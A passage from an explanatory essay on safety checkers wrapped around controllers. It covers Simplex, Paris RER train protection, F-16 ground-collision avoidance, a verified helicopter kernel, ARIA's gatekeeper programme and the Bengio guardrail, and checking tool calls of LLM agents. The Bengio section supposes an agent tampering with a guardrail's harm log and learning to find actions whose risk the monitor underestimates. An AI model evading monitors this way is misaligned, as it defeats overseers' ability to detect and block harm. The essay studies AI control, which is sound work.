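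They proposed to judge a new controller by its effect on the plant rather than by whether it agrees with the old one. The new controller may behave quite differently as long as the plant stays within its safety limits. The new unit first receives live data while the system monitors its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system turns the old unit off and the new one on. If the plant can't be stopped safely, a safety controller is ready to take over. The safety controller also handles all communication between the new unit and units elsewhere in the system, much as complete mediation requires.

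By 1995 they had two prototypes. In one, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug, but they could not make the control worse than it had been. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, also recommended it to firms that buy ready-made components and must cope with each vendor's upgrades and the bugs they bring.

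These were demonstrations, so we can't tell from them whether factories with Simplex went on to upgrade more often. But they show that a checker can help engineers replace an entrenched controller, as well as give them a reason to keep it.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a backup

Simplex still requires somebody to prove that the backup controller is safe and to work out when the module must switch. If the system's equations are linear, engineers have a standard method for both. For nonlinear systems, according to Mehmood and colleagues, no direct method exists. Their black-box version avoids the problem by checking a complete plan at every step:

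1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller produces a plan that begins with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout, and can stay safe forever after the plan ends, the module stores this plan in place of the previous one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

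If the new plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the new plan and carries out the next command of the old one. A self-driving car, for example, might always keep a stored plan to pull over and stop. As long as the module finds a new safe plan at each step, the car follows the advanced controller and never pulls over.

The proof is a short induction, like the one for shields. The decision module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so a system that starts with a safe plan always has one to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. Only the decision module has to be correct, and it needs an accurate model of the system.

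Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations of F-16 aircraft that all fly towards the centre of a circle. Their backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft. In a test with three, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the decision module set to require 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft more than 5,300 feet apart, which meant long detours. With the decision module, the closest approach was 1,600 feet and the aircraft stayed nearer to their intended routes. The design also kept fifteen aircraft safe.

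The laptop used for the simulations could simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating fifteen aircraft one after another, each for a minute ahead, would take about sixteen seconds, but the controllers in this test chose a new course every two seconds. An aircraft whose check is late remains safe because it follows its stored plan, but it makes no progress towards its destination. The F-16 tests also assumed that the aircraft would move exactly as simulated. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances only in a simpler test with robots, where the extra calculation took about two milliseconds.

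### Train protection on the Paris RER

In the early 1980s, line A of the RER, the regional railway that crosses Paris, was the most overloaded in the city. Drivers drove the trains by hand and followed signals beside the track, with at least two and a half minutes between trains. The operators wanted to cut this to two minutes without building another line. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes SACEM, the system the operators commissioned. A computer on each train checks the driver, who is the untrusted controller in this case. It calculates the train's speed and position relative to the train ahead and compares them with a safety curve. If the train goes outside the curve, the computer applies the emergency brake as a fallback.

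SACEM entered service in August 1988 at the old interval between trains and moved to a two-minute interval in May 1989. It was the first French railway system in which safety depended on software. The builders proved parts of the code with Hoare logic, in which an engineer writes down what must be true before and after each procedure runs, then proves that the code gets from one to the other. Afterwards they were unsure whether the separately proved parts fitted together, so they wrote a new specification from the top down in a formal language called B and found fifteen to twenty differences between it and the earlier proofs.

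About 9,000 of the 15,000 lines of software were critical to safety, and Craigen and colleagues count these as verified. The work took some 120,000 hours, or about 13 hours for each safety-critical line. The team formally proved 111 procedures in the software on the trains and 21 in the software beside the track, but relied on testing for hundreds of others. They validated the special processor only by testing, and checked the timing by simulation because B could not express real-time constraints.

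The proofs seem to have made the trains safer. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that the trains behaved unsafely in trials on the line after the planned validation was complete. Formal proof then helped engineers fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. After 26 years of operation, nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour. Bonvoisin worked for the Paris operator, an enthusiastic user of formal methods, but that enthusiasm is unlikely to explain such a long record.

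The gain in capacity is less clear. Cutting the interval from 150 to 120 seconds raises the possible number of trains from 24 an hour to 30, the 25 per cent improvement the government had promised. The checker made shorter intervals safe, but running more trains also required staff and equipment. A text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes an increase from 24 to 27 trains an hour in 2009, after the operator assigned more of both to the line.

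The SACEM safety system also stayed in place when its trains got a new controller. Almost thirty years after SACEM entered service, Alstom added automatic driving to it in less than two years.

### The F-16 and the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.

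Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre, and the difficulty is choosing when to use it. A pilot may have good reasons to fly low and fast, and would soon resent a system that kept interfering. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision, which amounts to the minimum interference that Bloem and colleagues asked of a shield. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment when the manoeuvre will still work. It uses the same switching rule as Simplex, with a human in place of the advanced controller.

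The Air Force began retrofitting F-16s with Auto GCAS in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. By July 2020 it had saved eleven pilots and ten aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft. The evidence for the system consists of flight tests and these rescues, not a formal proof. Thuloweit writes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that a test squadron "proved" the system, but he is referring to flight testing.

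A companion system for avoiding collisions between aircraft has been harder to put into service. Its algorithms passed a flight test programme in 2017, but the Air Force Research Laboratory later explained that the Air Force still could not field it because no suitable encrypted data link existed to tell each aircraft where the others were. A hill is already on the map, but avoiding another aircraft requires fresh and reliable information about it, even if the manoeuvre itself is not obviously harder.

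### A helicopter under attack

In 2013, hackers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, broke into the software of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked. In February 2017 the helicopter flew again, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes the changes engineers made between the two attacks, under a DARPA programme called HACMS.

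The mission computer had run one large Linux application that communicated with the ground, handled the camera and sent commands to a separate flight computer. The engineers first moved the whole application, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4, a small operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. This added no security, but it allowed them to divide the application into isolated parts with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the critical parts, including those that authenticate commands from the ground, and left the camera software, which they expected to have weaknesses, on Linux. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, and most of them were not specialists in formal methods.

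The attackers in 2017 had all the code and documentation, and the organisers gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine at the start, but they could not break out of it. The most they could do from inside was send false camera data to the mission software, which checked that data before using it.

The proofs cover the isolation. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its developers proved that the code does only what its specification allows. They also proved that, with a suitable configuration, no component can gain powers or change data beyond what the security policy allows. Further proofs cover some of the code that carries messages between components. The networking code had no such proof, and the critical parts were written in a language that rules out certain kinds of crash but doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019)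 lists gaps in seL4's own proofs, which did not cover start-up or rule out leaks through timing.

Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that HACMS researchers proved several properties of the whole system, such as protection against malformed messages. But the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the security of the entire helicopter was informal. The flight under attack tested that argument, as did a hacking convention in 2021, where nobody managed to take over a quadcopter from the same programme, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

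HACMS provided complete mediation, but it did not check whether a command was wise, so a properly authenticated order to fly into a hill would have reached the flight computer. The helicopter suggests that Anderson's warning about retrofits is not absolute, although the engineers had to take the mission software apart to achieve complete mediation.

### Machine-learned flight control

The closest precedent for a checker around a modern AI model is the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests machine-learned pilots. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had long been prohibited in flight control because it was risky and nothing independent could take over. The X-62A carries safety pilots who can disengage the AI at any time, though they never had to during its dogfights against a crewed aircraft.

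That reflects well on the AI, but it is little evidence about the backup, which was never used in those dogfights. The safety case also depends on human judgement, and the Air Force supports it with flight testing rather than a published proof about the learned controller.

The X-62A delivers some of what Sha and colleagues hoped for in 1995. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes much of the test programme's speed to the aircraft's safety trip system. Researchers can fly an AI agent, update it with the data and fly the new version within hours, without raising new questions about airworthiness. The tests have also become more demanding. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes flights in April 2026 in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts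 over eight flights.

Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The standard describes how to surround aircraft functions too complex to verify by the usual methods with a monitor, a switch and a trusted recovery function, much as Simplex does. It doesn't give regulatory approval to systems built this way. Civil regulators have moved slowly on machine learning itself, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI only in November 2025, with consultation running into 2026. The X-62A is a military research aircraft with pilots ready to take over, so its flights don't show whether a regulator would let an automatic monitor replace those pilots on a passenger aircraft.

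### Would the same approach work for an AI agent?

In the successful retrofits, the checkers had few actions to consider, could predict or directly control the consequences, had a safe fallback, and connected to the rest of the system through an interface that seldom changed. Whether a checker can be successfully retrofitted to an AI agent depends a good deal on what the agent's owner allows it to do.

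SACEM only has to decide whether to brake, and Auto GCAS only whether to pull up. A refund agent with five tools is similar, but a general-purpose agent that can write and run its own programs has no fixed list of actions to check. Two commands that look harmless separately may do damage together, and the checker would have to work out what the program does to detect this.

Prediction is probably the biggest obstacle. A train's braking distance can be calculated from its speed and brakes, and hills don't move, but nobody has comparable equations for how a customer will react to an email or how a change to one company's software will affect another's. An agent's checker can still enforce rules that don't depend on predictions, such as refund rules. HACMS protected the helicopter's commands without any model of flight, because its rules concerned who could send messages to whom.

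An agent's simplest fallback is to wait, which an aircraft can't do, but waiting isn't always safe halfway through a task. An agent moving records to a new database could lose them if the checker halts it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has written the new ones. Black-box Simplex suggests allowing each step only if the checker already has a tested plan for finishing the job or undoing it. That would work for a database with reliable backups, but not for sending an email, which can't be undone.

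The owner partly controls the interface. A new model can usually make the same tool calls as the old one, just as automatic driving could take over from drivers under SACEM. But if the agent has a web browser, its interface includes every site it can log in to, and those sites change without notice.

A general-purpose agent with a browser and a command line therefore meets few of these conditions, while an agent limited to a handful of well-defined tools may meet most of them. An organisation with a general-purpose agent could do what the helicopter's engineers did. They moved the dangerous powers out of the camera software's reach and put their effort into the small part that still had them, rather than trying to make the camera software trustworthy.

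## What did ARIA's gatekeeper programme propose, and why did it change course?

The checkers on trains and aircraft depend on equations that engineers worked out by hand. Describing a national power grid or a drug supply chain this way would take much more work. In 2024 ARIA, the British research-funding agency, launched Safeguarded AI, a programme that would have AI do much of this work. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is an AI-built checker that lets an AI system run something like a grid only if the system comes with a numerical limit on the chance that it will do harm.

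The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. But in November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work central to the design, and in 2026 it turned to tools for mathematical proof and to cybersecurity.

### The 2024 design

Companies mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, by asking them a fixed set of questions or having skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that such tests, like those run by the tiger teams of Anderson's day, give little confidence when they find no problems. He wanted a probability of harm that would hold for every starting condition in an infinite family.

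His design used copies of a frontier model, adapted for three jobs:

1. One copy would help experts write a world model of the task and a specification of what counts as safe. People would audit both.
2. Another would search for a proof that a controller meets the specification. It would deliver a proof certificate, which a small, formally verified program would check.
3. A third would become the controller itself. Engineers would retrain or shrink it until it performed well and the second copy could prove things about it.

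For a power grid, engineers and the first copy would describe how demand, weather and transmission lines behave, and set a limit on the chance of an overload. The second copy would then try to prove that the controller stays within that limit. If it found a situation where the controller failed, that situation would go back into the controller's training.

The design also included a backup policy. As in Simplex, this policy would take over whenever the system could not verify the main controller's next move. Dalrymple cites the black-box version of Simplex as an example of run-time checking.

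ARIA's workflow would have produced a new controller, whereas a shield leaves the existing one unchanged. A firm with an entrenched model could not have put this kind of gatekeeper around it and kept using the same model, because the proofs would apply to a retrained copy. If the firm later moved to a different model, it could have kept the world model and specification, but the new controller would have needed new proofs. Run-time checking with a backup, which was one of several options in 2024, is closer to a true wrapper because it checks actions as they arise.

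Dalrymple proposed to do this only for applications where the science is well understood and the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts, where small measurement errors don't ruin the forecast, and where an existing controller can serve as a baseline. His candidates included grid balancing, clinical trial design and the allocation of mobile phone channels. Predicting a customer's reaction to an email would fail the first two criteria.

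### What the proof would have to show

A typical specification in this design compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. Whatever the unknown facts turn out to be, if a person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, the probability that its actions lead to that person's injury must stay below a stated limit.

Comparing the controller with one that does nothing avoids blaming it for a storm that would have cut off the power anyway. But someone has to define "nothing". If the grid needs constant balancing, doing nothing causes a blackout, and even a rather bad controller would look harmless by comparison. The engineers would probably need to compare the new controller with the one already in use.

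People can assign reasonable probabilities to some unknowns, such as tomorrow's wind, but not to others, such as how people will respond to an untried kind of tariff. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. The gatekeeper would use probabilities where they were available and assume the worst elsewhere, as a shield does for every outcome in its safety game.

The certificate then has to establish a bound on probability for a system that may have infinitely many states. Among the kinds that Dalrymple lists are certificates based on supermartingales, which are quantities that never rise on average. Suppose somebody finds a function $V$ of the system's state $x$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

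$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le V(x_t).$$

Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $V(x_0)$, the value at the start. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with a tenth of a penny and plays games that are never in their favour has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching a full penny.

Here is a small example. A grid has $x$ units of power in reserve and fails if the reserve reaches zero. Under a certain controller, the reserve rises by one unit with probability 2/3 at each step and falls by one with probability 1/3. Take $V(x) = 2^{-x}$, which equals 1 when the reserve is empty. Its expected value after one step is

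$$\tfrac{2}{3}\, 2^{-(x+1)} + \tfrac{1}{3}\, 2^{-(x-1)} = 2^{-x}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 2^{-x},$$

so it doesn't rise on average. A grid that starts with ten units therefore has at most a $2^{-10}$ chance, or about 0.1 per cent, of ever running out.

A line of algebra covers every possible reserve and all future time, which no number of simulations could do. As with any proof certificate, an untrusted AI can search for it. But in a real system, the figures 2/3 and 1/3 would depend on what a neural network does in each state, so checking the certificate would involve reasoning about the network, which is hard for large networks. The third part of the design was therefore to train controllers that are easy to verify.

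### Guaranteed Safe AI

Three months after the first version of the thesis, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the wider family of such proposals. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible.

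Under this definition, a system qualifies if the verifier can show that its output meets the specification, no matter how the system was built or whether anyone understands its inner workings. An entrenched model behind a suitable checker could therefore count as guaranteed safe, although ARIA planned to retrain its models.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

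| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

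ARIA aimed for levels 2 to 4. A system can reach a high level by guaranteeing something modest. The refund checker, for example, is in a sense close to level 5 because its rules concern the order record and the tool call and require no forecast.

A similar scale ranks specifications in eight levels. Near the bottom, human judges go by their intuitions. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the water tank's, are in the middle. The top level would encode everything people might want in every context. Most of the engineering examples Dalrymple and colleagues give, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a controller inside a safe region, are limited properties.

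ARIA loosened its standard for the verifier soon after the launch. The first version of the thesis asked for sound bounds, meaning that if the proof checks out, the true risk in the world model cannot be higher than the stated figure. Version 1.1 also accepted estimates that are only guaranteed to become correct as computing time grows without limit, provided the method includes an adversarial search for bad cases. After an hour, such a method might put the risk at 1 in 1,000 when the right answer is 1 in 100, and there may be no way to tell how much longer the computation must run. The change made the programme more practical, but a gatekeeper that relied on these estimates would offer a weaker guarantee than most people expect from a proof.

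### A cautious bound from competing theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give this family's clearest answer to the problem of not knowing which world model is right, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence so far. One member is right, but we don't know which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one with the true theory may be outvoted. If we listen to the most worried member instead, we can't underestimate the risk, but a large enough committee will include someone who objects to almost any action.

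Their compromise is to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. Start with a prior probability for each theory and update it on the data $D$ by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well. Then rank the theories from most to least probable, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots$, and choose a cut-off $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the plausible set $S$ if it holds at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it:

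$$\tau_n \in S \iff P(\tau_n \mid D) \ \ge\ \kappa \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D).$$

The guardrail's estimate of the risk of an action $a$ is the highest figure that any theory in the set gives:

$$\max_{\tau \in S}\ P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau, D).$$

It blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold.

Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action does harm |
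|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

The guardrail's risk estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 keeps theory C in the set and gives an estimate of 40 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 excludes theory C and lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, which is below the probability-weighted average of 6.1 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the cut-off $\kappa$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory stays in the set forever, so the guardrail never underestimates the risk. The proof requires the true theory to be on the list from the beginning with a prior above zero. It doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

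They also have a simpler rule for independent observations, which picks the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. In the example this is theory C, with a product of 4 per cent. After enough data, the chosen theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

#### The exploding slot machine

The experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever pays a random amount around its own average, and the agent learns about the averages as it plays. If any single payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent is rewarded for high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety, much as a firm's pursuit of profit might.

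Bengio and colleagues started with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the levers give rewards. For each setting, they ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns and compared their two guardrails with one that used the average risk and one that was given the true risk, which would normally be unknown.

With a low cut-off, their main guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With a high cut-off, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. When an action had a true 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk. At cut-offs in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the opposite.

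For us to be 95 per cent sure that the cautious bound never underestimates the risk in this game, the cut-off would have to be below $0.05/1024$, or about 1 in 20,000. The experiment suggests that a guardrail with such a low cut-off would hardly let the agent play. Where the guardrail was useful, it was not clearly better than a simple average that doesn't use the theorem. A real system would have to consider far more than 1,024 theories, so the prior probability of the true one would usually be much lower.

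Even the guardrail that had access to the true risk let many agents die when its threshold was 10 per cent, because the risks it permitted added up over 25 turns. Risks add up in the same way with a simple probabilistic shield.

#### Tampering and the remaining problems

The plausible set does have an advantage over an average when an agent might tamper with the guardrail's evidence. Suppose the guardrail learns about harm from a log. The theories "harm happened" and "the log recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the log works, and an agent might exploit this by interfering with the log. A guardrail with a low enough cut-off would probably keep both theories in its set. If the "harm happened" theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail could then block the first attempt.

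Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, the first of which is excessive caution. The probabilities cannot be computed exactly for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and the system would have to search for the most worrying plausible theory each time the agent proposed an action. Complete theories of the world would be too large to handle, and somebody would have to turn the everyday meaning of "harm" into something that can be given a probability. Finally, the network would make errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

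Bengio has pursued the idea under the name Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk of another agent's actions. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. The theorem about plausible theories does not automatically apply to such a system, because a large neural network would only approximate the probabilities the theorem requires. Until someone can bound the approximation error, Scientist AI would be closer to a careful guard model than to a verified checker.

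### Would anyone agree to use it?

A gatekeeper slows its users down. If one country or company accepts the delay and another doesn't, the second may develop powerful AI first. Dalrymple argued that the main players could nevertheless agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought this would be rational if the safe route took less than 15 years to end the period of acute danger, and if safeguarded systems meanwhile earned more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would.

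He supported this with a game between two players. Each chooses the safe route or the mainstream one. An accident is worth 0 to everybody, and winning an unconstrained race without an accident is worth 1. The safe route is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of the mainstream one, because its users lose income for the first $T$ years. If they earn a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the full value in those years and all of it afterwards, then

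$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1 - \gamma^T) + \gamma^T,$$

where $\gamma$ is the value today of a pound next year, assuming that AI would otherwise yield the same amount annually. The discount rate is 5.33 per cent, the American central bank's interest rate at the time, so $\gamma = 1/1.0533$. For the outcome of a successful programme, the appendix takes $T = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 16.9$ per cent. Then $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.595, and

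$$\alpha \approx 0.169 \times 0.405 + 0.595 \approx 0.66.$$

The safe route would keep about 66 per cent of the value of the unconstrained one.

Whether this is enough depends on the chance of an accident on the mainstream route, which is 50 per cent in the model. The table gives one player's expected payoff, assuming for simplicity that the safe route has no accidents and that a player who races alone always wins. A player who loses an unconstrained race keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the winner's value.

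| | The other player is safe | The other player races |
|---|---|---|
| **This player is safe** | 0.66 | $0.5\,\beta$ |
| **This player races** | 0.5 | $0.25\,(1 + \beta)$ |

Each player does better by matching the other's choice. If the other player is safe, for example, being safe yields 0.66 and racing yields 0.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. It is stable for both players to be safe or for both to race, so a treaty could hold if each side trusted the other to keep it.

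Dalrymple believed that most people thought the safe route would take 30 years and earn 3 per cent of the value in the meantime. With those figures, $\alpha$ is only 23 per cent, and both players would rather race even if they could make a binding agreement. He hoped that a successful demonstration would change those estimates to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would raise $\alpha$ to 54 per cent, just enough for a stag hunt.

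#### How much depends on the assumptions

With the same simplifications, mutual safety is stable only if $\alpha$ exceeds the chance that the mainstream route goes well. When $\alpha$ is 0.66, the players must believe that the chance of an accident is above 34 per cent. A government that puts that chance at 10 per cent would race, because 0.9 is greater than 0.66.

Dalrymple chose the figure of 50 per cent as the least confident way to divide the probability between an accident and a good outcome, not as a forecast. This may be a fair way to express ignorance, but the players will act on their own beliefs, and many of the people building AI presumably put the chance of an accident well below that. Dalrymple showed how the game turns from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma as the chance of an accident falls, so that each player gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would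 prefer mutual restraint.

If the players are more patient and discount the future at 1 per cent a year, a rate Dalrymple also considered, $\alpha$ rises to 92 per cent and an accident chance of only 8 per cent is enough. The case for agreement is therefore much stronger for a government that cares about the next generation than for an investor who compares AI with other uses of capital.

The income earned along the way matters less than the 5 per cent condition suggests. Mutual safety would be stable for $T$ up to about 13.3 years if the safe route earned nothing until the end, and up to 14.4 years if it earned 5 per cent. So in this model, an extra year of speed helps stability about as much as all the economic value that the gatekeepers' early users were supposed to demonstrate.

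The most doubtful assumption, I think many readers will feel, is in the second term of the formula.

The model gives the safe players everything AI can offer after $T$ years, on the theory that safeguarded systems will by then have made society able to withstand rogue AI. If the danger lasted longer, $\alpha$ would fall towards $\alpha_0$, or 17 per cent, and hardly anyone would keep to the agreement. The model also has only two players, whereas with ten developers, one defector would be enough to restart the race.

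### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page records that up to five teams received funding to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA never made the main award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the teams. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed and the £18 million was meant to develop.

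ARIA next cancelled the planned second phase of its work on putting gatekeepers into use, for a different reason. The first phase had funded projects on physical and industrial applications, which were meant to show developers a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Dalrymple then moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

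Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, gives both reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than the first thesis assumed, so the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

Better frontier models should make a gatekeeper easier to build, since they are better at writing world models and finding proofs, but they also shorten the time available to persuade everyone to use one. The adoption argument assumed that the safe route could take ten years or more and that the players would control access to dangerous models. An agreement among leading developers does little about a model that anybody can download. ARIA's change of course is therefore stronger evidence against the political plan than against the gatekeeper's technical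 feasibility. The evidence against feasibility is weak because the programme stopped before it had tried to build a complete gatekeeper.

Others in the field were also lowering their ambitions. In late 2025 the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (Guaranteed Safe AI) changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the original paper but found it "very scifi", and saw more value in relatively easy, uncontroversial work that nobody was doing by default. The writer also thought the word "guarantee" was misleading because it doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence.

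### From gatekeepers to verified software

Dalrymple's first idea for the new direction was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. A verified firewall could protect those connections without anyone having to replace the old equipment behind them. It would be a checker around an entrenched system of conventional software and machinery rather than an AI model.

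The main obstacle has been the amount of work that proof requires. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the kernel that protected the helicopter, took about 27 person-years. She hopes that AI can do most of this work. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary language models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 27 per cent in Lean. In 2026 a team used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

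The zlib theorem has an unusually clear specification, because everyone agrees that a file should be unchanged after it is compressed and decompressed. There is no equally short statement of what a hospital's record system should do. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for real systems is still hard, and faster proof search does not remove that work.

ARIA invited bids for £20 million of cybersecurity projects, with a deadline of 1 July 2026, and has since chosen eight projects worth £22 million. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent group of attackers tests what they build. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for further proposals.

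### What survives of the gatekeeper

Several parts of the design are still in the programme. Ammann keeps proof certificates and formal specifications, including limits on harm compared with doing nothing. She also describes industrial systems made up of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination. The programme has dropped the plan to train special models for the workflow and the hope that gatekeepers would become the agreed way to release powerful AI.

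Some of the theoretical work has also continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page lists 22 theory projects, and ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of them as closed. The active projects include one on certifying AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, and one on supermartingale certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham.

The early application projects have produced less. ARIA had sought uses in energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials, but the project it now features concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners on products. ARIA says the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end and a few may receive extensions. The work is useful preparation,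 but the original aim was a gatekeeper in daily use with a quantitative guarantee, and ARIA cancelled the phase meant to deliver it.

The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which matters because the tools depend on AI to do a large share of the modelling. A proof checker can't catch a subtly wrong world model, so people will still have to audit the world models.

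ARIA may give an organisation with an entrenched model better tools for writing its own checker and proving it correct, but probably not a finished gatekeeper. The new cybersecurity projects also include work on containing AI agents.

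## Can a verified checker stand between a language-model agent and its tools?

Engineers have already built such checkers for language-model agents, and Amazon sells one to its cloud customers. These checkers are far more modest than ARIA's gatekeeper, since most only test each tool call against formal rules, without predicting its effects on the world. If an agent has a fixed set of well-defined tools, they do stop forbidden calls from running. It is much less certain that the rules allow all the work the agent ought to do.

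### Why check tool calls?

A language model only produces text. Nothing happens to a customer's money until another program reads that text and runs a tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong at this point, because the other program can wait for a verdict before it acts. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.)

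A tool call is easy for a checker to parse. The agent's reasoning may fill pages of free text, but a refund call consists of a tool name and a few arguments, such as an order number, an amount and a destination. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls partly for this reason. A checker can always determine whether a refund call's amount is at most £50, but not whether the agent means harm.

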